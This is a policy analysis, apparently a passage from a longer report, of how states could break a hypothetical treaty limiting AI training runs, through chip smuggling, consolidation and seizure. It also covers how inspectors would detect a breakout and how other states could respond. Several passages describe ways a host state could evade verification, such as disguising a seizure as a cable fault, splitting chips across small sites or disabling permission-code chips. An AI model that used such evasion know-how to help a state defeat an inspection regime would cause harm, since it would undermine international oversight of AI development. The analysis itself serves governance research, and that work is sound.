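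The experimental evidence comes from a much smaller scale. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8e23 FLOP, about half the level at which the draft's ban begins. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman considers it a robust finding that small clusters can cross the legal thresholds, but considers the exact values above 1e26 FLOP very uncertain. Some of the assumptions also favour the violator, who is assumed never to run out of fresh training data and to be willing to risk discovery for two years.

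Waiting that long makes sense only under an agreement. At present, a training run longer than about four and a half months isn't worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake it. Rahman assumes that the MIRI draft would reduce yearly growth to 6 per cent for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for investment, which would raise the limit to 740 days. A strict agreement therefore gives a violator time to use a method that would otherwise be too slow.

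The violator might do better to move the chips into a single data centre with fast links. The 4,706 clusters in the last row contain about 75,000 H100s, which could then complete a 1e26 FLOP run in 38 days and the reference run in 192, at 40 per cent utilization. But the data centre would be harder to hide than the slower network of small clusters, which is hard to recognize.

Recognizing the network would be difficult but possible. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because the volumes are modest and most traffic is encrypted. The violator faces a bigger risk from its technicians, who have to install and repair machines at hundreds or thousands of sites and might talk. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach people inside a government operation. Rahman gives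 chip registries with location checks and short-notice inspections a medium rating against states. Most existing chips can't report their location, but inspecting one cluster might reveal the rest.

Rahman also proposes counting memory as well as speed, so that owners would have to declare any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a 1e25 FLOP run by about half and require five times as many clusters for a model of the same quality. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives a higher figure, claiming that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. That is hard to reconcile with Rahman's table, where the cheapest arrangements for the two largest runs already comply with the memory limit. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.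 Rahman is more cautious and argues that no single measure would defeat a determined state, though several together could expose it.

Inspectors' task may also get harder as the methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier runs could cease to be physically detectable within a decade. For now, a state could break the draft's limit cheaply by linking small clusters, but this would be a poor way to complete the reference run.

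### Host states can hide chips too

The best published estimate of what a covert project could do, the 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in *AI 2040*, is for China, a host state. China has its own chip factories, thousands of AI engineers and a large declared industry from which to divert hardware. Most non-host states have none of these, and Alexander doubts that any country besides the United States and China could do much with AI. So 500,000 is probably far too high for a typical non-host, and its breakout time would be correspondingly longer.

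In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could. Each would also know a lot about how inspectors work, since its own officials would be inspecting the other.

A host could combine the two approaches by using hidden chips to test its code and find a training recipe that works, then seizing a million declared chips for the full-sized run. It would still have to bring the larger cluster under control, but it could skip many of the experiments that would otherwise follow the seizure. A few thousand hidden chips might be enough for this testing, though a non-host with that many could not complete the reference run within several years.

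## How long would a state need if chips were dispersed and loosely monitored?

Without consolidation, the United States could probably begin the reference run of 5e26 FLOP within days, because several American companies already own single sites big enough for it. A rich state with few chips would need about five months to four years to finish the run, depending on whether it rented computing power, smuggled chips or built a data centre. A state with neither chips nor money has no realistic way to complete the run.

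To compare these breakout times with those under consolidation, suppose that states agreed to ban large training runs but left chips distributed as they are today, with no international register or inspectors.

### Where the chips are

The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026, and a figure in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) implies about 22 million. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that pace has held, extrapolating gives a current total of around 50 million.

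Most AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) looked at individual supercomputers and found similar shares, with about three-quarters of the performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle data centre alone. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large, operational concentration of AI chips.

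Much of the computing power in the United States is in very large sites. The next table lists the world's five largest sites by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, and a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for comparison.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
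| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |

The five American sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of the extrapolated world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 mapped sites held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Some of these sites are fairly small, but the map is incomplete, and the missing sites surely include other large ones. By November, the map had grown to 99 sites, averaging about 160 megawatts each. A site of that size with modern chips could finish the reference run in about three months.

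These figures may overstate how much compute one training run could use. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. A state might therefore need to lay cables between buildings before it could use all of Colossus 2 for one training run.

### What is actually dispersed

"Dispersed" thus describes the control and monitoring of chips better than their location. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but they compete with one another and rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that other companies own the vast majority of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips, while OpenAI has the models and the researchers.

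Nobody keeps an international register of AI compute. Epoch AI relies on satellite images, building permits, customs records and company accounts, and most uncertainty ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. China's compute is even harder to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries two indirect methods, adding up every known source of chips and working backwards from what Chinese models must need.

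In the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that today's concentration of chips would make them much easier to track if governments tried. But Barnett expects the number of chips outside the big sites to grow unless governments intervene, and warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to count those in military data centres.

### A state with large clusters at home

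The United States would have to persuade or compel a company to use its chips for the forbidden run, but it wouldn't have to collect any. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national-defence orders ahead of other orders, although courts might not accept that it covers a run banned by treaty. The government could also pay for the computing time or take over the site.

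Some sites would be easier to requisition than others. SpaceXAI and Meta own large clusters and also develop their own models, so either could supply the chips, the code and the engineers. At New Carlisle, the government would need Amazon for the chips and Anthropic for nearly everything else. Companies don't leave a million chips idle, so in each case the government would also have to push out the cluster's current users.

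A willing company that was already training models on the site might need only a few days to stop its other jobs. For an unwilling company, the 10 days assumed earlier for seizing a running data centre seems a reasonable guess, though a long court case or a walkout by the engineers could make it take much longer. Colossus 2 could then finish the run in about 10 more days.

Consolidation on American soil would hardly change this, because moving small clusters into the largest data centres would only add chips to sites that already had enough. The inspectors matter more. Without them, the government could keep the project under the company's name and wouldn't have to expel anyone before starting.

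China is in a weaker position. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which puts that total at around 2 million. That would be plenty for a fast run if the chips were in one place, but many probably aren't. In reporting that Epoch AI collected, one dealer described companies ordering 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Horinger could do the reference run alone, but would need about six months.

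To go faster, Beijing would have to gather chips from many owners at a larger site. It could probably find most of them, because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China and their owners have less reason to hide them from their own government than from Washington. It could also power them, because China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and can override local opposition and speed up permits, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. But it would need suitable buildings and networks, which could take a year or more to construct if it didn't already have them.

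A consolidation agreement could do some of this work for China. If it moved chips from small clusters into large declared data centres with fast networks, China's stockpile would be much closer to ready for a single run. Consolidation therefore makes little difference to breakout time for the United States but may shorten it for China, though both have clusters at home. In return, the agreement would put inspectors at the new sites, and they could insist on slow connections between halls.

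China could also import new chips instead of gathering dispersed ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported from the United States in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so that order would also provide more computing power than China had in total at the end of 2025. New chips from a single supplier would be easier to install together than old ones from hundreds of owners.

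### A state with money but few chips

A state that could spend a few billion dollars but has no large cluster must first get one, though it could be far smaller than Colossus 2. At the average ratio of computing to power in the five largest sites, a 100-megawatt data centre holds about 110,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the reference run in a little over four months. The state could build such a data centre, rent one abroad or fill an existing building with smuggled chips.

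Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes to go from project approval to first operation in ten countries. The UAE is the fastest at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, the United Kingdom at 34, South Korea at 40 and Germany at 42. These estimates draw on completed and announced projects, and individual projects vary a lot. OpenAI had power running to the 147-megawatt first phase of Abilene in 13 months, whereas Colt took six years from buying the land to begin operating a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years among the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. A state with no experience of such projects could hardly plan on matching the four-month record.

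Most of the delay comes from getting electricity. A new data centre may wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five. A builder can avoid the grid queue by generating its own power from gas, which typically takes one to two years to arrange in the United States. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to deliver, and one of the biggest manufacturers has sold out through 2028. A government in a hurry could order state-owned utilities to serve the data centre first, as the UAE does. It might also cut off a smelter or a steelworks and use its connection, which no commercial developer could do.

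Chips usually arrive last. Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by December, so filling a site of this size can take about six months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow roughly a year for a 100-megawatt site to reach full capacity. A new customer might also have to wait for its order to be filled, since the leaders of most big AI companies say they can't get as many chips as they want.

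A state that rents chips avoids all the construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to earn nearly $200 million a month with 70 per cent of its capacity in use. At that price, renting the whole site for the length of the reference run would cost about $1.2 billion. American export controls generally allow even Chinese customers to rent advanced chips outside China, subject to sanctions checks and restrictions on how they use the chips. But the chips stay on someone else's territory, and the cloud company can stop the job if it learns what the customer is training or if its government tells it to.

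The best evidence on chip smuggling comes from China. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. A buyer who got every smuggled chip would have 110,000 H100-equivalents in under three months at the 2025 rate and in a little over eight months at the 2024 rate. Both annual estimates are very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter. Its 90 per cent confidence interval for the two years' combined total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

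Two alleged schemes account for most of the smuggling in the public record. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI converts that to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for the reference run in 103 days. The indictment says explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents if they held the same mix of chips as the full $2.5 billion. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could later find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Courts haven't yet tested most of these claims, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. But trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion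 of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

These cases show that a single network can move enough chips for a 2025-generation frontier run, even when a powerful government is trying to stop it, but not that any rich state could do the same. China has a large market of dealers, while a smaller state would have to create its own network. Even in China, no single buyer got all 480,000 smuggled chips, because companies compete for them. But most rich states face looser controls than China and could buy many chips openly, so they would need smugglers only if they wanted to hide the purchase.

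The table summarizes these routes for 110,000 H100-equivalents. The renting time and the one to three months for installing smuggled chips are invented, and the other figures follow from the evidence above.

| Route | Months before training | Months in total |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a data centre abroad | 1 to 3 | 5 to 7 |
| Smuggle chips into an existing data centre | 4 to 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Build as fast as Abilene's first phase | 13 | 17 |
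| Build at the UAE's typical pace | 22 | 26 |
| Build at Germany's typical pace | 42 | 46 |

The building times assume that all the chips are ready on the day the site opens, so the true figures could be up to a year longer. The smuggling time assumes that the state has a spare building with about 100 megawatts of power and cooling. Few states do, and one that had to build it would face the building times in the lower rows of the table, even if it already had the chips.

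### A state with neither

Most states have no large cluster and couldn't easily pay for one. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case bought only the servers, and a poor state would also need a building, a reliable 100 megawatts of power and people to run the cluster. Renting costs less, but $1.2 billion is a large part of many governments' budgets, and a cloud company would probably ask where such a customer got the money.

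A poor state could take part in a breakout only with outside help, for instance by lending its territory to a richer government that supplied the chips and engineers. The assembly time would then depend mostly on the richer government. In practice, a poor state has no breakout route of its own even when chips are dispersed, so it doesn't lose one when they are consolidated elsewhere.

### What consolidation changes

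The table below compares assembly times, excluding the run itself. It assumes that the consolidated chips are running and that a pooled stockpile holds about a million H100-equivalents. Like the table above, it mixes evidence with guesses.

| State | Chips dispersed | Each state consolidates its own chips | The state hosts a pooled stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 10 days | about 10 days | about 10 days |
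| China, for a million-chip run | perhaps a year or more | days or weeks if its new sites are large and networked | days or weeks |
| Rich state with few chips | 1 to 42 months | probably years | days or weeks |
| State with neither | no realistic route | no realistic route | weeks or months |

A rich state with few chips loses the most when others consolidate. It could no longer buy chips for an unmonitored site or rent a foreign cluster unobserved, leaving it with the slower routes in the previous section. It would also know this in advance, so if it expected an agreement within two years, it might start building or buying now, as Barnett fears. The UAE's fastest projects would be finished by then.

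Pooling has the opposite effect on whichever state receives the chips. Suppose the United States and China each refused to put chips on the other's territory and chose a small neutral country instead. That country's government, which previously had no way to do a frontier training run, would then have a million working chips at a site guarded by its own police. Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that a host doesn't automatically control the models trained on its soil and still depends on foreign suppliers for hardware. Neither point would matter much during a two-week run if the host had its own training code.

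As in the Gulf, a lack of skilled staff is a more immediate obstacle. The host would need the site's foreign engineers to stay, or another government to send replacements. Negotiators would therefore have to consider the host's allies too, because an ally that had lost its own means of getting a large cluster under the agreement could supply the team and the training code while the host supplied the chips.

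## How soon would other states know?

Other states would probably learn of an overt seizure within hours or days, because it would cut off the inspectors and instruments watching the site. They might not find a covert project for months or years. A host could also make the start of a seizure look like a power cut or a court case, and other governments would have to work out what was happening while the chips were already training models.

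### What sets off the alarm

*Article VII*, from a version of the MIRI draft published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would put every declared data centre under continuous on-site monitoring. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare what their chips are running, and the inspectorate could rerun some of those jobs at its own facility to check the declarations.

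Some of these methods would alert other states much sooner than others. Inspectors who meet soldiers at the gate can phone home within minutes, and if the soldiers take their phones, the inspectors' next missed call will raise the alarm. A live camera feed that goes dark is also obvious at once. A chip count reveals missing chips only when somebody next counts them, and the MIRI draft requires an updated register only every 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats counts and cameras mainly as a way to make sure that declared chips stay in the building, but a host that seizes the whole building doesn't need to move them.

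Live feeds may be hard to negotiate because they could leak secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest inspectors could instead read the instruments' logs on site while the owner supervises, as nuclear inspectors do. Unless an inspector lived at the site, though, nobody would read the logs until the next visit. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, would make continuous remote monitoring the main method and use on-site inspections to investigate anomalies. They base this on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, where international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

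Resident inspectors also have a precedent. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Inspectors at a data centre would have a harder job, because a forbidden training run could take place without anything leaving the site.

Baker and colleagues estimate that checking a site ten times as often costs roughly ten times as much. They see little point in getting a result a few hours sooner if governments will then spend days discussing it. Checks every few months, one option they mention, would be far too slow to catch a host that could finish 25 days after a seizure. Checks every few days would leave most of that time for a response.

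### Signals with an innocent explanation

A host that wanted to delay detection would start with steps that an honest government might also take, rather than with soldiers. It could report a cable fault that takes the monitoring feeds offline for a week, have a court suspend the foreign operator's licence, or let inspectors into every hall except one that it says is used for military work. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who check its training runs could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power, so even an honest host has a reason to keep them out.

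The host could also misuse part of the site while still cooperating. To catch this, inspectors would use what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They would estimate the chips' total work from power use and other measurements, then check whether the declared jobs explained nearly all of it.

The estimate would be rough. Suppose a site has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors assume that an honest operator achieves 50 per cent utilization. An honest operator that achieved only 45 per cent would leave a tenth of the site's chip time unexplained. A host secretly using 100,000 of the chips would leave the same amount unexplained, and could complete the reference run in about 145 days. Inspectors would either tolerate such a discrepancy and miss the run or accuse honest operators. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating achievable utilization more carefully and helping operators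 to reach it, which would reduce the unexplained time but not eliminate it.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell permitted work from training by power use alone if a state was trying to disguise the training. They prefer limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the site, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to train a large model efficiently. *Article VII* allows such limits. A host would then have to rewire the site before a large run, where inspectors could see the work.

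*Article VII* would also require the shutdown of chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Other states could therefore demand a shutdown without first proving that the host was cheating. The host could refuse, but a refusal would be much harder to explain than a cable fault.

### Finding a site that nobody declared

An undeclared site has no inspectors to expel or feeds to cut, so other states have to find the data centre itself. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think this would be for data centres of different sizes, along with the power the chips would draw (at 700 watts per H100) and the time they would need for training (at 40 per cent utilization).

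| H100-equivalents at one site | How easy to find | Power for the chips | Time to the draft's limit (1e24 FLOP) | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 70 MW | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | Probably traceable | 7 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.7 MW | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 0.07 MW | 289 days | 400 years |

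The judgements for the larger sizes are based on what a data centre looks like from above. Scher and colleagues note that a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically has a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive pattern of heat. The largest sites need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images, and burying the lines would take long enough for satellites to detect the digging. A state might hide the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters. Satellite images are only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and no help below that, where investigators would depend on sales records, informers and monitoring of the black market.

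Nobody seems to have tested these judgements by hiding a data centre and asking analysts to find it. Epoch AI has mapped dozens of large sites from public evidence, but their owners weren't trying to hide them. A site with more efficient chips would draw less power for the same number of H100-equivalents, which would make it harder to spot.

In the table, any single site small enough to escape notice would need decades for the reference run, but a state could divide 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents among 50 sites of 10,000, or 500 sites of 1,000. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that training across several sites loses little efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. By Rahman's figures, that assumption is too pessimistic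 for clusters of 16 chips, but it is more plausible for sites of 10,000, each of which could hold a large model. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for data centres, partly because a state could spread its chips across many small sites.

Scher and colleagues think locating large data centres could take days or weeks. Their timetable would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Under their own, faster assumptions, clusters of each size except the very largest would need about that long to reach 1e24 FLOP. However, the timetable depends on governments searching their own territory in good faith. Scher and colleagues give no date for finding a government's own hidden project, and they expect the search for such projects to continue after the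 two years.

### The layers of verification

Baker and colleagues are more sceptical about satellites. They treat satellite images, cameras and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. They rely mainly on six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

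| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of their own activity | Today's chips aren't secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Measurements don't match the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
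| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informers, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for other states to check |

The first three layers mostly don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until substantial research has been done. The other three could start with little preparation. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, not counting the people who built and ran the data centres. Baker and colleagues still call the reliability of these layers unclear, because a government could use a small, closely watched team, which could be even smaller if AI did more of the engineering.

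Opinions differ most about whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues at MIRI rate them as very useful for international verification at every size of cluster, whereas Rahman rates them as weak against states. There is no record of anyone blowing the whistle on a secret government AI project, so past cases can't settle the disagreement. Rahman's view seems the safer assumption for a state that can keep its engineers from travelling or speaking to foreigners, while Scher and colleagues' rating seems more plausible for a state that has to hire engineers from abroad.

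Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The work would include installing purpose-built monitoring hardware and setting up a data centre that all sides trust. They argue that spying and satellite images can reveal the broad outlines of another state's investment in chips and power, but not the details of what the chips compute.

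None of these estimates comes from a working system. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews for a working paper that hasn't had formal peer review. Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI draft and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the paper by Baker and colleagues. Agreement among these reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

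### From an alarm to a belief

Leaders are unlikely to threaten another government just because a monitoring camera has stopped working. They have to believe that a violation is under way, and how readily they should believe an alarm depends on how often such alarms are false.

Suppose an automatic system checks 100 declared data centres once a day, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. The system would produce about 365 false alarms in ten years. If there is one real violation in the same period, the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 366. Now suppose that hosts can explain 99 in 100 false alarms when asked, and that 1 in 20 of the hosts who can't explain one also refuses to admit extra inspectors. Assume, too, that the real violator never has a good explanation and always refuses.

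| Evidence so far | False alarms remaining per decade | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm | 365 | 0.3% |
| The host can't explain it | about 4 | about 22% |
| The host also refuses extra inspectors | about 0.2 | about 85% |

These figures are invented, but they show why governments need several pieces of evidence and why collecting them takes time. The calculation also assumes that each piece adds new information. One power cut can disable the cameras, the power meters and the network feed, so three failed instruments may be no more convincing than one. A careful violator would prepare an explanation, and might stage a few harmless outages first so that other states got used to them. Expelling every inspector at gunpoint, however, would convince most governments immediately, because it almost never has an innocent explanation.

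Baker and colleagues list steps a government could take when the evidence is unclear. It could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the host turn off some or all of its chips until the investigation ends. A shutdown protects everyone in the meantime but is expensive if the alarm is false. In the example above, acting on every automatic alarm would shut down each data centre about once every three years.

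Sending inspectors also takes time and permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. In their draft, however, an Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections (inspections of suspected sites). The council decides by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that, historically, states haven't called for challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They propose that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help when a host's allies want to ignore a violation, but inspectors would still have to sort through hundreds of false alarms.

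Even with better instruments, governments would have to decide how much certainty is enough. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much of that doubt to accept. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. In a dispute over a data centre, a government that didn't want a confrontation could always ask for more proof, and the run would continue while it waited.

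### Earlier warning, less time

Daley warns that if a monitoring system detects a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". The value of detection therefore depends on how much of the breakout time remains once other governments are convinced. In the next table, the completion times come from earlier sections, but the times at which other governments become convinced are invented. The covert site holds 110,000 H100-equivalents and is assumed to be built at the UAE's typical pace for an open project, though a secret one would probably take longer.

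| Violation | Time to finish | Others are sure after | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure of a million running chips | 25 days | 1 day | 24 days |
| The same seizure, disguised as a legal dispute | 25 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Secret use of 100,000 chips at a declared site | 145 days | 90 days | 55 days |
| Covert site, found during construction | 26 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| The same site, found after the run | 26 months | 27 months | none |

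A covert project could give other states more than a year to respond or no time at all, depending on when they find it. They would almost certainly notice an open seizure, but would then have only weeks to respond. For a small state that receives a pooled stockpile, consolidation replaces a long project that others might miss with a short one they would almost certainly notice. In the United States, where consolidation hardly changes breakout time, monitoring would give other states an earlier warning.

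## Could other states stop the run in time, and who gains from moving first?

Other states could probably stop a small country that seized a pooled stockpile of AI chips if they acted within about three weeks. Stopping the United States or China would be much harder, because attacking a nuclear-armed country risks nuclear war and most milder responses take longer than the training run. Nobody appears to have published estimates of how quickly each response would affect a running data centre, so times given here without a named source are judgements.

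### Diplomacy, sanctions and supplies

Governments can deliver a protest within hours, but the chips keep running until the host stops them. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, states begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and can then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Since the draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block a joint response to their own violations. However, Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to pursue enforcement in parallel, so the United States could act against China without China's vote.

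A small host that depends on foreign trade might give in to pressure from other states within days if no ally supported it. But a government that had spent months preparing a seizure would have expected the protests and probably decided to ignore them.

Sanctions hurt the host's economy much sooner than its data centre. Other governments can freeze bank accounts in a day, but the host already has its chips, its building and its power supply. A lack of spare parts would slow the run only slightly. If 10 per cent of the chips failed each year and the host couldn't replace any, a site with a million H100-equivalents would lose about 0.4 per cent of its chips during the 14.5-day reference run. A site with 100,000 would lose about 4 per cent during its 145-day run, delaying the run by around three days. Sanctions would matter more to a host that planned to keep training better models for years,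 since it would eventually need new chips.

Withdrawing services can work much faster if the host depends on foreigners to run the site. On the day of the seizure, a foreign operator can lock its accounts and tell its engineers to leave. If the host hasn't trained replacements, this could stop the work for weeks. Cutting off imported gas or electricity would be less reliable, because the host could keep the data centre running by rationing everyone else.

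The fastest non-violent response would use chips that need another country's permission to work. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes this for chips made after the scenario's agreement begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that American chips would have to keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. If either country stopped sending its code, the other's chips would stop working.

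The response time would then depend on how long each code lasted. A chip that needed a new code every day would stop within a day. If a code lasted 30 days, a host that moved just after a renewal could finish a 25-day breakout before the chips stopped. Kokotajlo acknowledges that somebody might hack the mechanism or build in a back door. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scenario, warns that a violator could secretly disable the mechanism beforehand.

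### Sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes increasingly forceful ways to stop a rival's AI project. The first are spying and covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with the training. The next are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, followed by military strikes on the data centre. The paper gives no estimate of how long any of these would take.

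Most of the time needed for a cyberattack goes into preparation. An intelligence agency that had broken into a site's control systems years earlier might be able to shut down the cooling within hours. One that began looking for a way in after the seizure could need months, by which time a million-chip run would be over. Consolidation makes preparation easier because every agency knows which sites matter. But if the host found foreign malware in a declared data centre, it might suspect the inspectors of planting it and expel them, which could help to destroy the agreement the malware was meant to enforce.

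Even a successful shutdown may only delay the run. If saboteurs cut the power for three days, the host loses those three days and any training done since it last saved the model. To delay the run by a month, they would have to attack repeatedly or cause damage that took a month to repair.

Secretly corrupting the training could delay the host for longer. If hackers altered the data or code and the host noticed only when it tested the finished model, it would have to repeat the whole run, which would take another 14.5 days with a million chips. But engineers test a model throughout its training, so they would probably notice serious corruption sooner.

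### Military attack

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. Amazon divides its UAE region into three separate zones so that losing one doesn't interrupt its services, but the drones knocked out two.

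Amazon reported that the March strikes on its data centers caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Two days after the strikes, the company said recovery in the UAE was making progress, but in mid-September Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline. Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes this claim to the Revolutionary Guards and Iranian state-linked media, so it is weaker evidence than Amazon's account of the March strikes.

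An outage of more than six months is longer than even a 100,000-chip site would need for the reference run. But a strike might stop a host for less time than that, because Amazon could send its customers to other regions, while a host in the middle of a forbidden run would give repairs priority over almost everything else. The host would still need the parts, and without a spare transformer it could wait years for power.

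Data centres are also easy targets. AP points out that guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but can't stop missiles, and that the buildings are hard to hide. A host could add air defences, but Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres above ground can't be defended against a capable attacker and that burying them would be slow and costly. Scher and colleagues are right that known, concentrated sites are easier to disable, so consolidation helps the attacker further. The attacker can plan the strike years in advance and has only a few places to hit.

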